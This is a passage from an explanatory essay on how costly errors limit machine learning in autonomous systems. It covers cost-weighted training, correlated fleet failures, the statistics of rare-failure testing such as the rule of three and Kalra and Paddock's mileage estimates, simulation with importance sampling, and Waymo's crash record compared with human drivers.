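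Weighting can even make a model worse. In the pneumonia example, Autor and colleagues compared a model trained with missed cases weighted 99 to 1 against one trained normally and adjusted afterwards. The normally trained model did better in every run, even when both were judged using the 99-to-1 weighting. It also did better on a standard set of everyday images. They attribute this to heavy weighting inflating all the predictions, which reduces what the model gains from learning finer distinctions. With a 99-to-1 weight, a patient with an even chance of pneumonia gets a score of 99% and one with an 80% chance gets about 99.7%, so the model gains little in training from distinguishing them.

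The robot study mentioned earlier, *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, is more favourable to weighting, but most of its evidence is simulated. In September 2026 its author, Rifa Ferzana of the University of Edinburgh, reported on 2,000 simulated runs in which a robot crossed a 20-metre-square arena with eight obstacles. Models used one second of data to predict whether the robot would fail in the next five. Ferzana used engineering judgement to set the costs at one unit for straying more than three metres from the direct route, five for coming within 0.8 metres of an obstacle, and 25 for a collision. The robot never collided with anything in the main simulation, so the highest cost did not affect those results.

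For logistic regression, the simplest of the four models, weighting caught many more near-misses but raised the false-alarm rate from 14% to 33%. The share of alarms that were real fell from 83% to 69%, and F1, which combines that share with the share of failures caught, fell from 0.853 to 0.804. The version that also adjusted to speed, distance and sensor noise had a false-alarm rate of 50%.

Those figures overstate the alarms' reliability, because Ferzana dropped most of the uneventful data before testing. Failures followed about 43% of the remaining samples but 8% of the original ones. If the false-alarm rates held on the full data, about a third of the alarms would be real without weighting and about a fifth with weighting.

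To test collisions, Ferzana weakened the robot's obstacle avoidance and ran another 600 simulations, 108 of which ended in a crash:

| Training method | Collision samples caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| No weighting by severity | 85.0% | 23.5% |
| Fixed costs | 96.6% | 41.3% |
| Costs adjusted to the situation | 98.4% | 79.9% |

Ferzana considers the last row defensible only where collisions are catastrophic, and thinks fixed costs are more practical for most uses. Ferzana also tested weighting on sensor data from a real wall-following robot. With weighting, logistic regression caught 100% of high-severity events, up from 68%, and its F1 score rose slightly. But the dataset contains no failures, so Ferzana used sharp right turns as a stand-in, and these were successful manoeuvres to avoid an obstacle.

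The choice of model mattered more than the weighting. In the main simulation, a stronger model, XGBoost, caught 99.8% of near-misses and had an F1 of 0.991 without any weighting by severity. Weighted logistic regression did worse on both measures. The simulated task was fairly easy, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere, but the result suggests that developers should try to improve the detector before accepting more false alarms.

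### Failures across a fleet

The expected-cost rule treats each decision separately, but machines that run the same model may all fail together.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 driverless cars, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stopping in the road on any given day. If the failures are independent, about one car stops each day, and ten or more stop on only about one day in nine million. If the failures all have the same cause, no car stops on 999 days out of 1,000, and every car stops on the other day. The average is still one stopped car a day, so if every stopped car did the same harm, the average harm would be the same too.

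But 1,000 stopped cars can block a city, including its ambulances, so they probably do far more than 1,000 times the harm of one. If harm grew with the square of the number of stopped cars, the shared failures would do about 500 times as much harm on average as the independent ones. A test that measures how often a single car fails would give the same result in both cases.

Shared errors also undermine backups. If two drones each miss 1% of the civilians in a target area, and their errors are independent, both will miss a given civilian one time in 10,000. If they run the same model and see the same view, both may miss that civilian one time in 100, and the second drone adds no protection. Sparrow and colleagues call such errors "coherent failures".

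In Wuhan on March 31, 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the road at once, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Local media reported that some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reported no injuries, although online videos showed other vehicles hitting some of the stopped cars from behind. Police blamed a "system failure" but had not yet established its cause, so the fault may have been in shared infrastructure and not in the driving model.

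In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before going ahead. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked at about the same time that a backlog built up, and the delays added to the congestion. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that this is hard to fix if the system treats each vehicle as independent. Asking for help caused much more delay when the whole fleet needed it at once than it does for one car on an ordinary day.

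### The price of caution

Waymo introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was new, but the extra caution no longer improved safety, at least in a crowded city during an emergency. After the power cut, Waymo began giving the cars information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively".

Braking has the same problem. If a car sees 1,000 objects that each have a 0.2% chance of being a pedestrian, a threshold of 0.001 makes it brake for all of them. It avoids about two collisions and makes about 998 needless stops. At the costs used above, braking is the better choice, since the stops cost 998 units and the collisions would have cost 2,000. But a sudden stop on a fast road could cause a crash from behind. If that raises the average cost of a needless stop to ten units, the stops cost almost 10,000 units and the car should keep going.

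Sparrow and colleagues describe a similar choice in Tesla's driver-assistance system, though they relied on press reports from before the official crash investigations finished. The car's radar raised many false alarms about stationary objects. To avoid frequent and possibly dangerous stops, the system ignored those signals and left the driver to avoid real obstacles. This reduced false positives but increased false negatives, so it was safe only if the driver was paying attention.

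Military radar shows when a system has to trade missed threats against false alarms. A Doppler radar finds moving objects by the change they cause in the frequency of the returning signal. Fast vehicles stand out, so if the radar misses them, something is broken and engineers can fix it without accepting more false alarms. Slow vehicles are harder to separate from wind-blown clutter, and a higher threshold removes false alarms only by missing more vehicles. Some stationary targets look just like their background, and no setting will find them. For many autonomous systems, nobody can yet say in advance which of these situations applies. A team may therefore accept more missed threats when a better design would have avoided them, or spend years trying to fix a problem that can't be fixed.

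Caution also reduces how much work a system can do. Brom and Weigang looked for thresholds that would keep Jev at least 99% accurate on the Portuguese requests it handled alone. A threshold based on a simple estimate let it handle 848 of every 1,000 requests, but missed the accuracy target in 39% of repeated trials. A stricter statistical method missed the target in 1.4% of trials, but let Jev handle only 338 requests. The other 662 would have to go to a person, so the stricter method is useful only if there are enough people to handle them.

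## How much testing would show that a costly error is rare enough?

The more harm an error does, the rarer it has to be before a system is worth using. Testers can try to show that an error is rare by running the system many times and counting the failures. But they need a very large number of trials to show that an error is very rare, even if the system never fails.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same probability *p* of failing in every trial, and the result of one trial doesn't affect the next. It passes one trial with probability 1 − *p*, so it passes *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. After *n* passes, testers want to know how large *p* could still be. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would have produced such a good result less than 5% of the time. The largest value left is the one for which

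$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, for example, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who have never seen a particular complication, as long as they have treated more than 30 patients.

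A 95% confidence limit means that a system failing more often than the limit would get through the whole test less than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the system is good enough, because that chance also depends on what the testers knew about the system beforehand.

Sparrow and colleagues give two typical limits on catastrophic failure for systems containing explosives, the looser of which is one in a million. Showing by trials alone that a system meets that limit would take three million trials without a failure. Those trials would last almost six years at one a minute, day and night, or more than 800 years at ten live trials a day.

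A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million trials, and two raise it to about 6.3 million. The team also has to choose its test plan in advance. Suppose it plans to stop at three million trials but continues to 4.7 million if there is one failure. A system with a true failure rate of exactly one in a million then has two opportunities to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to almost 8%.

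Good systems can fail the test too. A system with a true failure rate of one in ten million, ten times better than required, still has about a 26% chance of at least one failure in three million trials.

The upper limit can also mislead someone who uses it as the failure rate in the expected-cost rule. Suppose a new system has passed 1,000 trials without a failure, and the old system is known to fail 0.2% of the time. If every failure rate seemed equally likely before the trials, the new system's expected failure rate is now about 0.1%, half that of the old one. But its upper limit is 0.3%, so using that number would favour the old system. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using all the available knowledge and the whole range of uncertainty, because deliberately cautious numbers can lead to worse decisions later.

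### Matching a human driver

The best-known use of this arithmetic is Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In 2013, crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock asked how far autonomous cars would have to drive without killing anyone to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. They treated each mile as a trial:

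$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.0000000109)} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

The rule of three gives the same answer, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving at 25 miles an hour, 24 hours a day, would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

This is the most favourable case, because a fleet as safe as human drivers would kill about three people on average over that distance. Researchers need some deaths to count if they want to estimate the death rate rather than just set a limit on it. The random variation in a count is roughly its square root, so they would need about 96 deaths to estimate the rate to within 20%. At the human death rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles.

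Showing that the cars are safer than people takes even more driving. Suppose the cars kill 20% fewer people per mile. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would kill about 124 people and the cars about 99. The difference of 25 is about two and a half times the typical random variation in the cars' total, which gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With 5 billion miles, the chance is only 50%. If the cars are only 5% safer, an 80% chance requires 215 billion miles, which would take the same 100 cars almost 10,000 years.

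Less serious outcomes are much easier to measure because they happen more often:

| What the miles have to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

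Developers can therefore learn a lot about minor crashes long before they learn much about deaths. But a low rate of minor crashes is only indirect evidence about the rate of deaths, since a car could avoid scrapes in car parks and still fail to detect a pedestrian on a fast road.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting self-driving cars on sale. Commercial fleets such as Waymo's have since made it practical to drive hundreds of millions of miles, but they do so by carrying passengers, after someone has already decided to allow the cars on the road.

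Even the billions of miles may be too few. The calculation uses a known, fixed human death rate, but the rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, and it varies with the road, the weather and the driver. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to other safety engineers, Koopman (2025) points out that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering baseline, for example by comparing their cars' record in easy conditions with a human average that includes dangerous ones.

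### The limits of testing software

Engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars. Civil aviation has required some equipment to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

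In the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test software to such a standard. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years, and one failure is not enough for a good estimate.

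Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. One is to fix bugs as they appear and predict future reliability from the rate of improvement. They took data from an experiment in which programmers removed bugs from a program one at a time, and extended the trend until it reached the aviation standard. The programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years.

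Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because testers tend to find the bugs that cause frequent failures first. The remaining bugs take longer to find, and fixing each one helps less. In one military command system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error about once in 5,000 years of running.

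The other approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote, but this doesn't shorten the testing. If each version is wrong once in a million runs and the errors are independent, two or more will be wrong together only about three times in a trillion runs. However, people tend to make similar mistakes on difficult problems. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and far more of their errors coincided than independence would predict. A team could show that shared errors are rare enough only by testing the combined system, which would take as long as before.

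Littlewood and Strigini put the general result in terms of betting odds. Suppose a program has run for *t* hours without failing, and nobody has any other reason to think it reliable. The chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is then

$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 and only about a 0.1% chance of another million. For an even chance of another billion, testers would need to have seen a billion already. Other evidence, such as a simple design or a good record with similar products, can improve the odds. But Littlewood and Strigini found that such evidence was seldom strong enough to make up a gap of several orders of magnitude.

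Much faster computers now let developers run far more tests in simulation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and held that it was still valid, though they had never meant to set a fixed numerical limit for all systems. With enough simulated tests, the number of trials may stop being the main source of doubt. Engineers then have to worry more about whether they can trust the simulator and the program that marks each result as right or wrong.

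### Testing what the system will do

The rule of three applies only to the conditions tested. Suppose a vehicle fails only in rain at night, on one in 10,000 such trips, and these make up a tenth of its trips in service. Its overall failure rate is one in 100,000, ten times a limit of one in a million. It would still complete three million test trips in daylight without a failure.

If testers know how often each condition occurs, they can test the conditions separately and combine the results. They usually don't know this for a new military vehicle, because nobody has records of the places and conditions in which it will fight. Sparrow and colleagues expect the relevant distributions to be unknown for autonomous systems "even in the absence of an adversary".

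Civilian developers can at least record ordinary traffic, but an autonomous car may change the traffic around it. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that lingers in another driver's blind spot and so gets cut off more often. Recordings of human drivers would understate how often that car gets cut off.

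The system also has to stay the same during testing. Koopman warns that each software update, which might come as often as every week, could invalidate earlier experience. On the strictest view, the mileage count would restart at zero after each update. A company that updated its cars weekly would then have to drive 275 million miles in a week, which would take about 65,000 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

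That view is probably too strict, since a new map icon shouldn't affect the brakes. But someone has to show that a change is harmless. Littlewood and Strigini argue that after a repair, the surest way to rule out a new fault is another long period of use without a failure.

Testers must also notice the failures. If they recognise only half of them, a run with no recorded failures is compatible with a true rate as high as 6/*n*, twice the usual limit. This matters much more for a targeting system whose mistakes may go undiscovered than for collisions, which are hard to miss.

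### Too many situations

An autonomous vehicle's behaviour may depend on many sensor readings, its past observations, its mission and the actions it is evaluating. Every added condition multiplies the number of possible combinations, which engineers call the state-space explosion. Twenty conditions with ten possible values each produce 100 billion billion combinations. A computer that tested a million combinations a second would take about three million years to test them all.

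Testers of complex software can't infer how it will behave in conditions between the ones they tested, whereas testers of a tyre can. Littlewood and Strigini emphasise that a small change in the input to complex software can completely change the output, and that failures come from particular, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from too much of one kind of stress.

A large state space doesn't by itself stop testers from trying a representative sample, although Sparrow and colleagues say it does. The rule of three depends on the number of trials, not the number of possible situations, just as a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate in a country of 100 million as in a country of one million. If testers could draw situations at random with the frequencies that the system will meet in use, three million trials without an error would be enough for a limit of one in a million. Testers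 usually don't know those frequencies and don't have the time or money for so many trials.

### An opponent who chooses

In war, how often an error occurs may depend on an enemy who wants the system to fail. Suppose a drone's software mistakes a bus for a missile launcher only when the bus has a certain pattern of shadows on its roof. If the pattern appears by chance once in ten million sightings, the drone would probably get through three million random trials without making this mistake. But an enemy who discovers the pattern can paint it on every bus, and the drone may then be wrong every time.

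In general, the failure rate is an average over all the situations the system could meet:

$$\text{failure rate} = \sum_x P(x)\,f(x)$$

Here *P*(*x*) is how often situation *x* occurs and *f*(*x*) is the chance that the system fails in it. Random trials put a limit on this sum, the average chance of failure, for the *P*(*x*) used in the trials. The enemy can change *P*(*x*) by making situations where *f*(*x*) is close to one as common as possible. Even a very small average in the trials puts almost no limit on the new average.

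The enemy still has to find the weakness and be able to exploit it. A weakness that appears only when the sun is at a particular angle, for example, can't be exploited at midnight. But paint, decoys and false radio signals are often cheap, and one trick may work on a whole fleet. Testers therefore have to search for such weaknesses as well as sample typical conditions.

### Making rare events frequent

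When no enemy chooses the situations, simulation can greatly reduce the number of trials. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) calls ordinary random simulation "prohibitively inefficient" for rare failures, because almost every simulated journey is uneventful. Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in the simulator, then corrects for this by giving each one less weight in the final calculation.

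Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously on one in every 100,000 laps of a test route. The autonomous car crashes on 20% of those laps and on no others, so its true crash rate is two per million laps. A million laps of ordinary simulation would produce about two crashes.

Now suppose the engineers make the other driver cut in on half of all laps. In 1,000 laps there are about 500 dangerous cut-ins and 100 crashes. The engineers have made each cut-in 50,000 times as common as it is on the road, so they count each crash as one 50,000th of a crash:

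$$\frac{100 \times \frac{1}{50{,}000}}{1{,}000} = 0.000002$$

The estimate is again two crashes per million laps, but it is based on 100 simulated crashes instead of two. The engineers would have needed about 50 million laps of ordinary simulation to see as many.

In real traffic, many vehicles could do something dangerous at any moment. Liu and colleagues' simulator looks at each possible manoeuvre by each nearby vehicle and multiplies how likely it is by how likely it is to cause a crash. It picks the vehicle with the highest total and makes that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more common, while the rest drive normally. For each lap, it calculates a weight:

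$$w = \frac{\text{probability of these events in ordinary traffic}}{\text{probability of these events in the altered simulation}}$$

The estimated crash rate per lap is the sum of the weights of the laps that ended in a crash, divided by the total number of laps.

The weights correct for changes the engineers made, but not for events they left out of the simulator. Suppose that on one real lap in 100,000, an overturned lorry blocks the road and the car always hits it. The true crash rate is then 12 in a million laps. If the simulator has no overturned lorries, its estimate will still be about two in a million, and running more laps will only make the engineers more confident in that wrong estimate.

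A dangerous event that is in the simulator can also be tested too rarely. Liu and colleagues treat the car under test as a black box, so they use a model of human driving to judge which manoeuvres are likely to cause a crash. But an autonomous car may fail in a situation that a person would find easy. The simulator would not make that situation more common, so a rare failure of this kind could go undetected for a very long time.

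The estimate also depends on how often dangerous events happen in real traffic. If dangerous cut-ins in the earlier example actually happen on one lap in 10,000, the estimated crash rate is ten times too low.

### The Michigan tests

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports what a team led by the University of Michigan found when it used these methods on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system popular with researchers. The paper came out in October 2026, but an earlier version, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), appeared in May 2025, so some of the tests may be considerably older than the latest papers.

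The first test resembled a driving exam with 14 skills, such as following another car and turning right. For each skill, the researchers simulated between 33 and 99 situations of varying difficulty and ran each one three times. Autoware failed a skill if it collided even once, and it passed six of the 14. It stopped for traffic lights and for pedestrians at crossings, but hit pedestrians who crossed elsewhere in 79% of runs. The researchers chose many difficult situations, so the 79% does not show how often it would hit pedestrians on an ordinary street.

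When a car avoids a collision in one situation, Liu and colleagues assume that it would also do so in similar ones. They count a narrower range of situations as similar when the test is harder. This assumption lets 36 versions of a cut-in support a claim of 95% confidence. Under the rule of three, 36 random cut-ins without a collision would still leave a failure rate of about 8% possible. The assumption is reasonable for braking distances, but software behaviour can change suddenly, as Littlewood and Strigini warn.

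There was an example of such a change in the second test, where Autoware drove laps of a simulated town with six sets of traffic lights and three roundabouts. At one roundabout it sometimes stopped and could not start again, but only when an entering car was in a particular position relative to it, and most entering cars caused no trouble. The researchers reported the fault, and Autoware's developers fixed it.

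The researchers also used the second test to estimate the crash rate. They ran about 3,500 laps with importance sampling, stopping a lap early if the car crashed. After weighting the crashes, they estimated 0.00301 crashes per mile, or about one every 330 miles. The rate for human drivers in Michigan was 0.000003 per mile, or about one every 330,000 miles, so Autoware crashed about 1,000 times as often.

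To create realistic dangers, the researchers gave each simulated driver a small chance of briefly failing to notice one of the six nearest vehicles. They then adjusted the chances of different mistakes until the mix of crashes resembled real crash records. With only human drivers, the simulator produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, against 3.00 on real roads. The match is encouraging, but it partly results from the adjustment and doesn't show that the simulator would predict crashes it wasn't adjusted to fit.

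The researchers also bypassed Autoware's perception software and gave Autoware the exact position of every object. Its crash rate therefore leaves out any crash caused by failing to detect a pedestrian or misjudging a car's position, and would probably have been higher with real sensors.

The comparison with human drivers is imperfect because the human figure comes from crash records, while a simulator records every bump. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that counting unreported crashes would roughly double the American crash rate. Autoware's rate would still be about 500 times the human rate, so unreported crashes can't explain the difference. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Autoware may not perform as well as commercial systems such as Waymo's, so its crash rate is weak evidence about driverless taxis.

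A crash rate this high is also easy to detect. If Autoware drove 1,000 ordinary miles in the same simulated town, it would have about a 95% chance of crashing at least once. To show with 95% confidence that a much better car matched the human crash rate, testers would need about a million miles without a crash, or a simulator accurate enough to replace that driving. The Michigan results are therefore good evidence that the method can find a dangerous system, but much weaker evidence that it could certify a safe one.

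The team also tested real cars on a closed track. A Tesla passed all ten of its tests, five with a dummy car turning left across its path and five with a dummy child crossing the road. Liu and colleagues present these tests only as a demonstration of the method. Even if the ten tests had been a random sample of such encounters, the result would be compatible with a collision rate of about one in four.

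## What have driverless cars shown?

In 2018, Haugh and colleagues allowed driverless cars as the main exception to their argument, and these cars are now its best test. If costly errors keep machine learning from succeeding, driverless cars should still be in development or hurt people more often than human drivers do. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

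### Waymo's record

Waymo publishes its crash rates beside an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed in the same places:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

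These figures include crashes that were somebody else's fault. Over the whole distance, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, and Waymo's cars had three. Three is a small number, so Waymo may have been lucky. But even if nine were more typical, that would still be about 85% fewer than human drivers would have had.

The rates for single cities are less reliable. Waymo lists 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta because its cars had none there in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would average about two over that distance, and a fleet with the same crash rate would have none about 15% of the time by chance.

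The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark. The reduction was smaller for rear-end injury crashes, with 88 against a predicted 169. These now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

### The human benchmark

To calculate a benchmark for human drivers, Waymo starts with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, then weights each part of a city by how much Waymo's cars drive there. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If Waymo does three-quarters of its driving downtown and the rest in the suburbs, the benchmark is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2, or five crashes per million miles.

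Many crashes are never reported to police. Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so for every 68 in police records it assumes 100 took place. This raises the estimated injury-crash rate for human drivers by almost half. Without the correction, Waymo's cars would have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so those comparisons probably understate its cars' advantage slightly.

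Waymo excludes freeways because its cars have driven too few miles on them for a useful comparison, so the results apply only to surface streets. The benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day, and none of the five areas gets much snow.

The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is a reasonable baseline for predicting whether Waymo's cars will reduce injuries, since those people are on the road. But beating it doesn't show that the cars drive as well as a sober, attentive person. Human drivers also have older cars on average, though this seems to matter little. Waymo cites an insurance study covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the average car and 90% fewer than recent models.

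### Independent checks

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) avoided guessing how many crashes people fail to report. They are researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Companies must report their automated vehicles' crashes, including very minor ones, to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. The researchers read the descriptions of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name.

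They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 of 736 crashes, and 64 of those involved a Waymo car with no human driver. Those 64 crashes amount to 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Injury crashes were 81% less frequent.

The results differed a lot between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, although Waymo had only two crashes there, in just over half a million miles.

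The estimated reduction in injury crashes depends heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues get 1.27 from police records for the wider urban area. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes and its weighting towards busy streets probably explain much of the gap, but perhaps not all of it. A deliberately harsh test compares the injury rate from Waymo's own figures, 0.67, with the overall human rate in the IIHS study, 1.49. Waymo's rate is still 55% lower. The size of the reduction is therefore quite uncertain, but it's hard to find a reasonable benchmark under which there is none.

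Some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars rather than better driving. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes, the car had nobody inside to hurt. Jang (2026) estimates in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that empty cars explain about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars in how often a crash injures someone. Empty cars can't explain the drop in airbag deployments, because Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car.

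Jang mainly studies which types of crash driverless cars have, rather than how often they crash. That comparison doesn't need mileage figures, so it can include every company that files reports, although Waymo still accounts for 79% of the driverless crashes. Jang used a language model to sort the written descriptions into federal crash categories. Crashes while turning across the path of an oncoming vehicle and crashes with no other vehicle made up a clearly smaller share of driverless crashes, each between about a fifth and just over half of its usual share. The model picked the right category only 74% of the time. According to Jang's checks, these mistakes don't explain the result for single-vehicle crashes, but the evidence on turning is weaker.

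In the more severe rear-end crashes, other vehicles ran into the driverless car about eight times as often as it ran into the vehicle ahead. But Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often per mile than they hit human drivers' cars. There were only 13 such crashes, so the difference could be chance, but there is no sign that Waymo's cautious braking has caused more of them.

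### Deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough to get a statistically significant result. Its mileage is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet with no deaths would need, but they used a national death rate that included freeways.

The IIHS study allows a rough comparison of fatal crashes on city streets. Human drivers in the areas it covered were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would be in about six over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had three crashes with a serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, unless police reports are missing. A fleet with the human rate would have only about a 1 in 400 chance of driving that far without a fatal crash. But it would have three or fewer about 15% of the time, so if all three of Waymo's crashes were fatal,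 luck couldn't be ruled out.

The serious-injury record is still useful evidence about deaths, since many crashes that cause serious injuries could also have killed someone. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator, with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on the simulator's accuracy.

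All of these figures combine many versions of the software, and a new version could be worse. Waymo can now check this fairly quickly for serious injuries. Waymo (2026) reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, so a new version would cover 14 million miles in less than four weeks. If it had no serious-injury crashes in that distance, Waymo could be 95% confident that it was no worse than the human benchmark. For fatal crashes, the same test would take about 136 million miles, or eight months without a significant change to the software.

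### How Waymo made errors affordable

The simplest way to find mistakes before they hurt anyone is to put a trained driver at the wheel. Suppose an early version makes a mistake every 10,000 miles that would cause a crash if uncorrected, and the driver catches 99 out of 100. Over 100,000 miles, the company sees about ten mistakes and has a one-in-ten chance of a crash. The driver has cut the harm per error, *c* in the earlier formula, by a factor of 100, so the company can learn from 100 times as many errors for the same harm.

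Waymo also tests with drivers before it carries passengers in a new city. Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) describes a plan to begin there by mapping a city's streets and testing with specialist drivers. With a map made in advance, the software does not have to work out every junction as the car reaches it.

San Diego shows the later stages. California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved Waymo's expansion there in November 2025 (Waymo, *Advice Letter 0004*). By July 2026, Waymo was preparing to remove the human supervisors in San Diego and three other cities (Holt, 2026, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*). It began gradually opening the service to the public in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage across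 San Diego and four other places within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

A separate state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, had to approve the plan for passengers' safety. It did so in August 2026, almost nine months after the first approval (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026).

Starting small limits the harm from a bad system. Waymo drove 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. Even if its first cars had been ten times as dangerous as human drivers there, they would have had only about a 7% chance of a serious crash in 2020.

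Waymo also tests its software in simulation and compares its collision avoidance with that of a modeled driver who is sober and always watching the hazard, a tougher standard than the average human driver. It checks every new version against set criteria before release, and later uses the crash record to test whether that process works.

Unlike an aircraft in flight, a car can also stop when its software is unsure. Waymo's cars can ask a remote worker for information too. Jang found that driverless cars were stationary in 65% of sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, compared with 6% for human-driven cars. A stationary car usually does less harm than a moving one, but it may block other people, as Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco power cut.

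Once Waymo knows about a mistake, it can change every car, and sometimes it changes where they drive before it has a permanent fix. In spring 2026 it found that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It had no permanent fix, so it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, and every affected car had these changes by 20 April.

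A quick software update does not always fix the problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again while its lights were still flashing. Waymo sent out new software, but Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed the remedy. NHTSA is investigating why. Federal investigators are also examining a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries.

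### The Uber and Cruise crashes

These safeguards can fail, and two other companies' programmes ended after crashes in which they did.

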